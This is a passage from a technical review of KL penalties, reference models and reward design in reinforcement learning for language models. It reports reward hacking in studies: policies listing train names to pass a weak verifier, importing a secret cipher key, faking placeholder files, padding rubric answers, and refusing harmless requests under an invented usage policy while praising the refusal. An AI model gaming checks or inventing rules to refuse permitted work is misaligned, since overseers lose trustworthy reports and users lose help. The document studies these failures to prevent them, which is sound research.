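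The experiment has other limits. The experimenters took β = 0.05 from their work on human preferences and did not tune it for mathematics, so a weaker penalty might have harmed the smaller model less. The responses had at most 768 tokens, so the experiment did not test the argument about long reasoning. The judge was no more capable than the larger policy, which made it easy to exploit.

In the formula for the best policy, with a β of 0.05, a gain of 2 points offsets 40 nats of log-ratio. If the starting model solves a problem 3% of the time, solving it every time requires a shift of only about 3.5 nats, which incurs a penalty of less than 0.2 points. The best policy under this penalty would therefore solve nearly all such problems, so the smaller model's loss probably reflects slower learning rather than a worse target.

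The exploit was a different kind of text, made up of extra brackets and invented tags, which the paper reports in a run of the smaller model. If the larger model used the same trick, a long enough string of them could easily add more than 40 nats of divergence from the reference, and the penalty would then outweigh the reward. Nobody measured this, so it is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, an anchor works best against exploits that the reference would almost never write and does little against exploits in ordinary text.

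### Checks that pass wrong answers

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied an exploit in ordinary text. Their puzzles describe several trains and say which ones go east. The model has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", and a program checks whether the rule sorts the trains correctly. A response that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule. To catch this, the researchers built a second check that renames all the trains and cars before running the response, so that only a real rule passes.

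They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, each on a different check, and scored both copies with both checks. In the copy trained on the weak check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak check's score kept climbing while the renaming check's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the copy trained with renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

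Helff and colleagues did not test a KL penalty. They used the default Olmo 3 recipe, which Ackermann and colleagues list among those without one. A penalty may not have helped much, because a list of names is short and uses the correct syntax, so writing one adds few nats of KL divergence from the starting model. On a hard puzzle, the starting model may well be more likely to write the list than to find the rule. If so, the best policy under a KL penalty would be too, since both answers get the same reward.

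The same exploit appears in released models. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini gave more than 80 such answers at its highest reasoning setting, and the smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 gave only four, and in at least one of them the list was disguised as a rule. The evidence is less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion that the behaviour is specific to models trained on verifiable rewards. The models it classed as trained without them never gave such answers, but two of the three Olmo models tested had this training and never did either. The paper's account of how OpenAI trained its models is also a guess. A comparison of two 32-billion-parameter Olmo models is more informative. Olmo 3 never used the shortcut, while Olmo 3.1, which had longer training of the same type, used it 13 times.

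Weak checks are common in practice. Ivison and colleagues generated 14,601 terminal tasks, each with its own tests, and asked a strong judge model to look for faults. It judged the tests too weak to enforce a correct solution in 76.4% of the tasks and found the answer in the starting files of another 10.9%. It found no fault in only 7.7%. The team had the judge model repair what it could and discarded about 1,000 tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting set solved 65.6% of an easier benchmark, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the unrepaired tasks. On a harder benchmark the scores were 29.6% and 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

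The trained model still sometimes cheated after the repair. In a light review of its work on a public benchmark, the team found two clear cases. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program's code. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then made placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero because the benchmark's tests were good enough to reject them.

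### Random errors and repeatable ones

Researchers disagree about how much damage a faulty check does. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In the first, training on verifiable rewards is robust to wrongly accepted answers, and any hacking was already present in the starting model. The paper cites experiments with up to 20% noise in the check for this account. In the second, training amplifies the hacking. For this account, the paper cites experiments in which systematic errors delayed, stalled or collapsed training.

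Both could be right. Suppose a check passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, independently at random each time. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Training still favours right answers, though the difference in reward is only 60% of what a perfect check would give. Now suppose that one trick always passes. It earns 1, more than the average for a right answer, and the policy only has to find it once or twice for training to reinforce it.

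An anchor is a poor remedy for the random errors because it doesn't make the check more accurate. Right answers are now ahead by only 0.6 points, so the same β holds them back as much as a β two-thirds larger would with a perfect check. The anchor may help against the trick, depending on how improbable the trick is under the reference.

### Checks that fail right answers

A check can also be too strict. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to operate phones and websites from screenshots. They used recorded demonstrations as training data and rewarded the model according to how well its next action matched the recorded one. But a shopper can often find a product online by either typing its name into the search box or browsing through a menu. If the demonstrator searched, a model that opens the menu gets no credit, just as if it had pressed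 a random button. The paper calls this *partial verifiability*.

A policy rewarded for matching recorded actions can improve its score by picking up the demonstrators' habits, without completing more tasks. Yang and colleagues found that in their setting, a moderate KL penalty was critical for keeping *offline* scores (matches with recorded actions) predictive of *online* success (tasks completed on a live system). They acknowledge that dropping the penalty often helps in standard training on verifiable rewards.

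They give two reasons for using an anchor. First, the reward is ambiguous, so training makes valid alternatives less likely along with real mistakes. Anchoring to a model that gave those alternatives some probability limits the damage. Second, the screens in the training data come from the demonstrators' actions, so a policy that has changed a great deal will reach screens the data never covered. They also addressed the ambiguity more directly by reducing the weight of updates that make an action less likely.

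The complete recipe raised success on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, by 15.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The recipe also included new training data and a different imitation method, so these gains do not show how much the penalty contributed.

### Choosing by how the check can be wrong

Asking what mistakes the check can make is more useful than asking whether the task is verifiable. School mathematics, train puzzles and phone tasks all count as verifiable, but the evidence suggests treating each differently. The steps below start with those that take the least effort.

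1. Try to fool the check before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see where it fails. Typical defects are code checkers that run only the visible tests or treat printed output as proof that a program works. Where a valid answer should survive a change of names, as in the train puzzles, the check can test for that too. If a defect turns up, repair it. An anchor strong enough to suppress a known exploit will usually hold back good answers as well.

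2. Have people or a more reliable check grade a sample of the responses that pass, and repeat this during training. The reward curve is no substitute. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers. If the sample contains few errors and they have no common pattern, start with β at zero and limit drift from the sampling policy instead.

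3. If some wrong answers pass reliably and the check is beyond repair, estimate whether an anchor would stop them. Compute the log-probability of a few examples under the reference model and compare it with that of honest answers to the same prompts. An exploit stops paying when the extra nats, multiplied by β, exceed the extra reward. For strange strings of symbols, a modest β may be enough. For a plausible shortcut it will not be, and the reward needs another component. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that earlier work on checkable instructions added a reward model or a judge to assess whether the response did what the user wanted. This means running another model throughout training, and that model can make mistakes of its own.

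4. If the check fails many right answers, first try to make it accept more of them. If that is impossible, as with recorded demonstrations, use a moderate penalty and give less weight to updates that push responses down. Choose between versions of the model by their success on real tasks.

5. If the check is accurate but covers only part of what matters, measure the rest. Test the abilities that the model had before training, and add an anchor if they decline. The results in *RL's Razor* suggest that they often will not. Test new problems as well, since over-optimisation can occur even when the check is correct.

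6. Before a long run, train briefly with and without the penalty on the model in question, and compare the results using something better than the training reward. The cost of a given β can differ greatly between models, as it did on GSM8K. A brief comparison can still miss a late exploit, however. In the train puzzles, the first 250 steps gave no sign of one.

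## Anchoring when a judge, a rubric or a model answer gives the reward

When a mechanical check accepts wrong answers, trainers can often build a better one, as the researchers with the train puzzles did by renaming the trains. They can hardly do this for a request such as "How do I tell my sister I can't come to her wedding?", because many good replies are possible, differing in length, tone and content, and no program can identify them. A judge model scores the replies instead, with or without a rubric, and its errors tend to depend on surface features such as length, headings and disclaimers.

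Surface features are a problem because the same ones earn credit on almost every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the criterion "well-organized", which recurs across rubrics. A policy can meet that criterion everywhere by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. By contrast, listing trains by name earned reward only in train puzzles. Surface exploits also consist of ordinary text, so a padded answer may be no less probable under the reference model than a better one. In that case, a KL penalty discourages the padded answer no more than the better one.

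### Rubric training in medicine and science

The most detailed study of this problem is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. In each domain, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded saved responses against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the reward. On the model's responses before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on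 92% in both domains.

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Every 25 steps, the researchers also measured what share of the criteria the policy had just begun to get credit for were rejected by all three panel models. That share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. When policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the share climbed as it had for the smaller policy.

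The researchers had a model sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In a third of cases, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. In another fifth, the response addressed the right topic but didn't make the required claim. For example, one medical criterion requires the response to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, but a lenient judge might accept any remark about blood volume. Other responses got credit for claims that the judge inferred but they didn't state, or for claims that lacked a required reason or qualification.

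The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy produced more and more of the responses that judges already misjudged at the start, and it doesn't seem to have found new kinds of error to exploit, so trainers could look for these errors before training.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Training had made the answers nearly three times as long. On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91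 lower for conciseness.

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something (a fact, a disclaimer, a format), and less than 9% penalised errors or other unwanted content. Extra statements could therefore earn credit and were seldom penalised when false.

The 78.4% probably overstates the damage. The instructions for judging without a rubric listed conciseness as a criterion and told judges to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the panel's majority preferred the original model in only 57% of comparisons, excluding ties. The trained model's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.21 to 0.32. It seems to have learned to cover more of what physicians ask for while making more false statements, but no physicians were asked which model's answers they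 preferred.

### Does a KL penalty help?

All of these runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.01, and there was still a lot of hacking. No run omitted the penalty, so the experiment cannot show how much hacking it prevented.

Such a penalty doesn't prevent padding because the extra text can gain more reward than the penalty removes. The medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, so if the weights are equal, meeting one more criterion adds 0.033 points. Suppose the reference model would end its answer at a certain point nine times out of ten. A policy that always continues departs from the reference by 2.3 nats there, which subtracts 0.023 points at a β of 0.01. If the extra paragraph meets a single additional criterion, the gain outweighs this deduction. The paragraph itself adds little to the penalty if it is what the reference would have written had it continued.

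GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation, which has the same effect as leaving them undivided and multiplying β by that standard deviation. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, a β of 0.01 acts like 0.001.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, varied the strength of the KL penalty. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the true reward, trained smaller judges on those scores, and trained policies against the smaller judges. For the KL test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on general instructions, and a 14-billion-parameter judge scored each response from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. They tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy showed similar reward hacking at every value when GPT-OSS-120B scored its responses.

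This seems to conflict with the school-mathematics experiment, in which a β of 0.05 kept a policy from fooling its judge with brackets and invented tags. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

One factor is the size of the reward, which affects how far the policy can move from the reference at a given β. The mathematics judge's 2 points could offset the penalty for at most 40 nats of departure. A rise from 0 to 9 can offset the penalty for 90 nats at a β of 0.1 and 9,000 nats at 0.001. If the scores within a group differ by less than a point or so, dividing by their standard deviation raises those figures. Comparing β across experiments is therefore of little use unless the reward scales match.

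The judges differed even more. The mathematics judge had 1.5 billion parameters and gave high marks to gibberish. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on about 164,000 scored examples, and it agreed closely with the stronger judge on ordinary responses. Such a judge may reject strings of symbols and leave only exploits that read like real answers, which require far fewer nats of KL divergence from the reference model. If so, a KL penalty helps less as the judge improves. Two experiments are not enough to establish that, and the paper does not describe the exploits in its KL test.

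It does describe one from another set of runs, in which a policy learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. If the starting model would refuse a given harmless request one time in a thousand, always refusing it adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of about 0.7 points on a ten-level scale when β is 0.1. The invented policy would add more, but language models assign fairly high probability to such fluent, repetitive English.

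A moderate penalty for moving away from the starting model was critical for the phone and website agents in *GUI-Libra*. Their reward marked down correct actions that the starting model already took some of the time. A judge that overrates padding makes a different error, because it rewards poor answers. Staying near the starting model offers little protection against this error if that model also pads its answers.

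A large enough β, well above 0.1, would stop any hacking because it would stop the policy from changing at all. In the sweep, no β in the usual range was enough to stop hacking with that judge.

The invented usage policy also shows that researchers can miss hacking if they rely on a judge's scores. It came from runs with judges that reasoned before scoring, which Liu and colleagues had trained partly on the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B. These runs looked like the study's success because GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the trained policies kept rising to the end. Then the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it had used the same trick consistently. The judge already had instructions to look for attempts to manipulate the score, and stricter wording did not help. The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's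 creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

### Tying the reward to trusted text

So far, "anchoring" has meant keeping the policy near a reference model. In this literature it can also mean anchoring the reward, where trainers score each response by how closely it resembles text they trust, such as a model answer or a set of human examples. Unlike a KL penalty, this kind of reward can pull the policy toward answers that the reference model would never have given, but it can also give a good answer a low score because it differs from the examples. Trainers can combine this reward with a KL penalty in the same objective.

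**Reward chains.** Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, turn model answers into something a program can check. Their method, RLVRR, works like this:

1. A language model reads the prompt and lists the key points that a good answer must address.
2. For each key point, it picks out short keywords from a model answer. Together these make up about 15% of the text.
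3. During training, a program finds the keywords in the policy's response and compares their order with the order in the model answer. The score for a key point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that both share, divided by the number of keyword matches in whichever text has more. The content reward is the average over key points.
4. The language model also writes a few small programs that check whether a response resembles the model answer in length, layout and formatting. Their weighted results form the style reward.
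5. The final reward is the average of content and style, and the training objective subtracts a KL penalty from it.

Suppose the prompt asks how to treat a cold, and the keywords for one key point are "rest", "fluids" and "paracetamol", in that order. A response that uses them in that order scores 1. One that repeats the whole sequence three times scores 0.33, because it has nine matches and only three fit that order. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, without penalizing repetition, the policy wrote extremely long answers and its average over five open-ended benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

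But a response that recommends sleep, plenty of water and paracetamol also scores 0.33, although the advice is the same. The response also loses style points if it is one kind paragraph and the model answer is a bulleted list. Taking the best match for each key point from three model answers reduces these problems, but GPT-4o-mini wrote all three, so they are probably similar in wording and format.

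The method still beat the alternatives in the paper. Training from a 3-billion-parameter base model gave an average score of 31.1 with RLVRR, 28.8 with a reward model and 28.3 with a judge using a checklist. RLVRR also added under 1% to the time per training step, while the reward model added about 8%. To test whether RLVRR reduced variety, the authors sampled five responses to each prompt and found about as much variation as with the reward model. This is reassuring about the policy's range of wording, but it does not test whether the reward underrates good, unconventional answers. Most of the benchmarks also relied on a judge from the same company as the model that wrote the references, and the two may favor similar answers.

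GLM-5's developers dropped the KL penalty and used human-written answers as exemplars. The risk to other good answers depends on how training uses an exemplar. Training the model to imitate it makes that answer more likely without directly labelling other good answers as worse. If a judge instead compares each response with the exemplar, any response written differently can score lower. For example, if the exemplar for the wedding question is brief and dry, the judge may give a warmer reply a lower score than a reader would.

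**Human demonstrations and a check.** In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the discriminator, to tell human-written responses from the policy's. The reward is the check's result (1 or 0) multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote the response, so a wrong response gets zero reward however human it looks. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so if the policy overuses a habit, the discriminator soon learns to recognize responses with that habit as the policy's.

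They report results on three tasks. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone also raised accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed check, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, while the model trained on the check alone ended up exploiting the flaw. In fiction, where a judge's preference replaced the check, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, and the stories were more varied than those from training on the judge alone.

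In theory, a perfect discriminator gives a feature the value h/(h + p), where h is how often the feature appears in the human examples and p is how often it appears in the policy's responses. If the policy matches the human rate, the value is one half. If the policy shows the feature 1,000 times as often as humans do, the value is about 0.001, which removes almost the entire reward. A KL penalty with a β of 0.05 would subtract only 0.35 points for a response 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. *Right in the Right Way* also includes a KL penalty in its objective, but reports that it was generally less effective at preserving variety and human-like structure.

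The same severity can lower the reward for a good response. A feature that never appears in the human examples has a value of zero, so a correct answer with that feature gets no more reward than a wrong one. For example, if the best way to repair a badly designed program is to rewrite it, but nearly all the human examples are small edits, a rewrite that passes every test still gets almost no reward. Trainers can limit this problem by choosing what they show the discriminator. For stories, Damani and colleagues showed it a compressed description instead of the full text, so it could not penalise a story for details missing from the description.

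### Repairing the rubric

Rubric Dropout changes the reward in a simpler way. At each training step, it randomly leaves out some of a rubric's criteria and scores all the responses to a prompt on the rest. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

Randomly dropping criteria is meant to stop a shortcut aimed at one criterion from raising the reward at every step. Suppose response A leads its group because it meets one criterion with a weight of 4, and response B leads by the same amount because it meets four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads shrink to 2 on average, but A's has a standard deviation of 2 and B's has one of 1, so the signal in favour of A is noisier. The average push toward A is still as strong as the push toward B, at least before GRPO rescales the scores. Dropout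 should therefore slow this kind of exploit without removing the incentive for it. It also doesn't address faults that no criterion covers.

Yang and colleagues tested this on medical and science rubrics with Qwen3 models of three sizes. GPT-4o-mini gave the reward, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policies on separate benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

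| Parameters | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Peak scores during training were about the same with and without dropout in most cases, but scores fell less afterwards with dropout. Without dropout, the largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were left out. In the medical runs, leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none.

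The medical gains are weak evidence because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The largest gain, 3 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, the only setup run twice. Its second run scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The science gains are more likely to be real because they are larger and appear at every size and setting.

A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria together. If two criteria reward the same behaviour, dropping each independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time, so the behaviour is still rewarded in the other three quarters. The paper reports a further gain of 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the same medical model, on which ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

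Other fixes focus on the best responses. Mahmoud and colleagues cite *Chasing the Tail* (2025) for the observation that reward errors are especially serious among high-scoring responses. The formula for the best policy may explain why. Once most responses meet the easy criteria, an excellent answer and a padded one may both score 0.9, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. If a new criterion puts the excellent answer 0.1 ahead, its odds against the padded one rise about 22,000-fold at a β of 0.01. A criterion that wrongly puts the padded answer 0.1 ahead shifts the odds towards it by the same factor.

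Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, write their rubrics with this in mind, preferring criteria that still separate responses when all of them are acceptable. They add an overall score from the judge to cover what the rubric leaves out, and small programs to check explicit requirements such as a word limit. Training on the combined reward raised four models' average scores over five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. On a creative writing benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 59.4 to 79.8. These gains compare the full method with the untrained models, so they do not show how much the more selective criteria contributed. Most parts of the reward also rely on a judge, as do most of the benchmarks.

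### A mixed run with mathematics, advice and fiction

A model can be trained on mathematics and open-ended tasks together with little loss on either. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 mathematics problems, rewarded by a mechanical check, and 5,000 open-ended prompts, rewarded by RLVRR. It averaged 51.9 on mathematics, the same as a model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, and 30.7 on open-ended tasks, against 31.1 for a model trained only on those. When a reward model scored the open-ended half instead, the averages fell to 50.4 and 28.2. A poor reward on one part of the data may therefore also hurt performance on the other.

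Each group of responses belongs to one prompt, so the trainer can set β separately for each kind of task. For mathematics problems with a reliable answer checker, zero is a reasonable starting value.

For advice, most of the effort should go into the reward:

- Use the strongest judge the budget allows, and split any criterion that asks for two things.
- Add criteria that take away credit for false claims and padding, along with an overall score.
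- Leave out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. This costs almost nothing, even if the benefit turns out to be small.
- Keep a small KL penalty as protection against gibberish, without expecting it to stop padding.

Fiction needs a different reward, because a rubric or keyword list taken from one story would reward retellings of it. Comparing the output with many human stories is safer. If the trainer adds a discriminator, it should be given only the features that should stay human-like, such as pacing or the amount of dialogue, so that it doesn't penalize strange plots. A small KL penalty also helps here, because it favours keeping the reference model's relative probabilities among stories with equal scores. The trainer should also measure variety across many stories, because a judge that reads one story at a time cannot detect that they all have the same ending.

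When training mixes checkable and judged prompts, dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation can amplify noise from the judge. On a mathematics problem that the policy solves half the time, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. On an advice prompt, the rubric scores might differ by only 0.05, and much of that is noise. The division gives both sets of scores the same spread, so the noise affects the policy as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does. Weng and colleagues leave out the division, which seems the better choice for judged prompts.

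Finally, giving each task its own β does not isolate the tasks, because training on any of the three changes the same parameters. If the fiction gets worse, a short run without the mathematics prompts will show whether they are the cause. It helps to know this before strengthening the anchor on fiction, which might only keep the stories from improving.

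## Choosing the reference model and deciding when to replace it

A stronger anchor keeps the policy closer to its reference model, so the result depends on what that model does well. The reference is usually a frozen copy that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). This copy must process every sampled response to supply log-probabilities, which takes a lot of compute at scale.

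### Four candidates

The base model, which has only learned to predict text, has the widest range of styles and methods. Anchoring to it protects that range but also ties the policy to a model that may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

The fine-tuned model is narrower but more useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as encoding fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. The fine-tuned model also suits training with a reward model, because developers often train the reward model on comparisons between the fine-tuned model's responses, as Ackermann and colleagues did.

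A third option is the best checkpoint so far, the saved copy of the policy with the highest score on held-out tests. It protects earlier progress, but only the progress that the tests can measure. The last option is a recent copy of the policy, which guards against sudden changes but doesn't stop abilities from eroding gradually.

Some evidence that a stronger reference helps comes from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that weakening the KL constraint generally improved results up to a point. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), weakening the constraint raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 12.36 to 16.25, and a stronger reference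 raised it further to 20.25. A Llama 3 model worked less well as the reference, possibly because a model from another family phrases things differently, so the penalty is above zero before training starts and partly penalises harmless differences in style.

### Why a weak reference blocks learning

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, treat planning as finding a path through a network of nodes joined by one-way links. The prompt gives a start node and a target node, and the model writes the path one node at a time. It earns a reward of 1 if the path is valid. They assume that the model chooses each next node based only on the current node and the target.

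Without a KL penalty, a model's outputs provably tend to keep getting less varied even after the model is always right. In an experiment on a 100-node graph, a one-layer model ended up producing a single path for each pair of start and target nodes, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as its paths became less varied.

With a penalty of strength β, training can settle only where each next node k has either zero probability or

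q(k) ∝ q_ref(k) · exp( p(k) / β )

where p(k) is the probability that a path through k turns out to be valid, given how the policy continues from there. This resembles the formula for the best policy, applied one step at a time.

Suppose the reference gives two valid next nodes probabilities of 30% and 20%, and all the other nodes are dead ends. If the policy always finishes correctly after a valid step, a β of 0.2 raises these probabilities to 59.6% and 39.7%, so the policy is almost always right and still uses both routes. If the reference gives the valid nodes only 0.3% and 0.2%, the same β raises them to 43% combined. But a reference this weak is probably weak at later steps too. If the policy completes only 40% of the paths that begin with a valid step (p(k) = 0.4), the two nodes together get less than 4%.

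Wang and colleagues think studies disagree about the KL penalty because it preserves useful variety when the reference model is capable but holds back learning when the reference is weak. The size of β matters as much. At a β of 0.05, the valid nodes in the weakest case would reach 94% if training finds them.

### What happens in a reset

A *reference reset* replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used resets to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter model improving over a long training run on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following.

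The penalty starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The reward has a maximum and the divergence does not, so further gains in reward become smaller while the penalty for obtaining them keeps growing. Eventually the KL term dominates the loss and the updates shrink. A reset then works as follows:

1. Copy the parameters of a recent version of the policy into the reference model.
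2. Clear the optimiser's state. The AdamW optimiser keeps running averages of each parameter's past gradients and their squares, which determine its next steps. Those averages come partly from the old penalty.
3. Resume training. If the copy is of the current policy, the log-ratio is zero again for every response.

NVIDIA's team reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and also described sudden rises in divergence as a sign of trouble. When they extended their first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, validation scores continued to improve.

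Of the recipe's eight runs, that second one provides the clearest evidence, because later resets came alongside new data, a penalty for answers that failed to end, more samples per prompt or a longer response limit. But the second run also cleared the optimiser state when it replaced the reference, so it does not separate their effects. β was also only 0.0001, so a log-ratio of 1,000 nats would subtract only 0.1 points of reward. The KL penalty may therefore not have been the main thing holding the policy back.

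### Repeated resets weaken the anchor

A reset leaves β unchanged but moves the policy that training aims for. Suppose every stage reaches its best policy. The first stage starts from the original reference π₀ and ends at

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp( r / β )

The second stage uses π₁ as its reference, so it ends at

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp( r / β ) ∝ π₀ · exp( 2r / β )

After k stages the result is

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp( k·r / β ) = π₀ · exp( r / (β/k) )

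which is the best policy for a single stage at strength β/k.

In the earlier three-answer example, when the exploit starts at 2%, the first stage with β = 0.5 raises its probability to 5.2%. If the reference is reset to the current policy after each stage, the next four stages raise it to 13%, 29%, 51% and 72.5%. A single stage at β = 0.1 also reaches 72.5%. Each stage moves the policy at most 0.13 nats from that stage's reference, but the final policy is 2.4 nats from the original. By the fifth stage, the exploit is also the reference's most common answer, so the penalty discourages moving away from it.

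### Testing the equivalence on summaries

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summarizing Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. They replaced the reference model every 200 steps and tuned β separately for each method. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. In a second experiment, on general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's response to a reference response.

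| Task | Model | Before RL | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions | Qwen 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

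Resets greatly improved three of the four summarisation models but didn't help the fourth, the 1.5B Qwen model. The 1B Pythia model with resets beat the 2.8B model without them. On general instructions the results were mixed. Across three repetitions of the whole pipeline with the 1.5B model, resets changed performance by −2.8, −0.5 and +3.9 points. Those runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and stopped early, which left less time for over-optimisation.

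For the 1B Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets. A fixed β of 0.06 should have the same target policy as resets at 0.3 after five stages. At step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, as expected from the algebra, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third and so on. This did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

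The schedule did much worse than resetting, which suggests that real stages stop short of their optimum. If the previous stage had reached its best policy, the objective after a reset would be k times the scheduled objective, plus a constant, so both methods would have the same optimal policy. An exploit that the policy has not found before a reset remains rare in the new reference, and the penalty then discourages it at a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.06. This may account for some of the gain from resetting, but the experiments do not isolate this effect.

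### Two explanations for why resets help

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead training to flatter optima, where small changes to the model's parameters barely lower the reward. They think reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp peak, such as a high score that depends on peculiar formatting. In a run with the 1B model, the gradient grew sharply after each reset and then shrank, mostly after the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the reward model made smaller errors on its summaries. Longer stages also generally worked better. These findings led them to penalise the size of the gradient directly.

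Their proof assumes that responses vary continuously, but text does not. They also acknowledge that the reward can be wrong in a flat region. Padding is a likely example, because one more filler sentence may barely change a judge's score. Flatness and accuracy rose together in the measurements, but this doesn't show that one causes the other.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain why resets help even when the reward has no errors. They prove that the best response can become extremely rare during training while the average reward rises.

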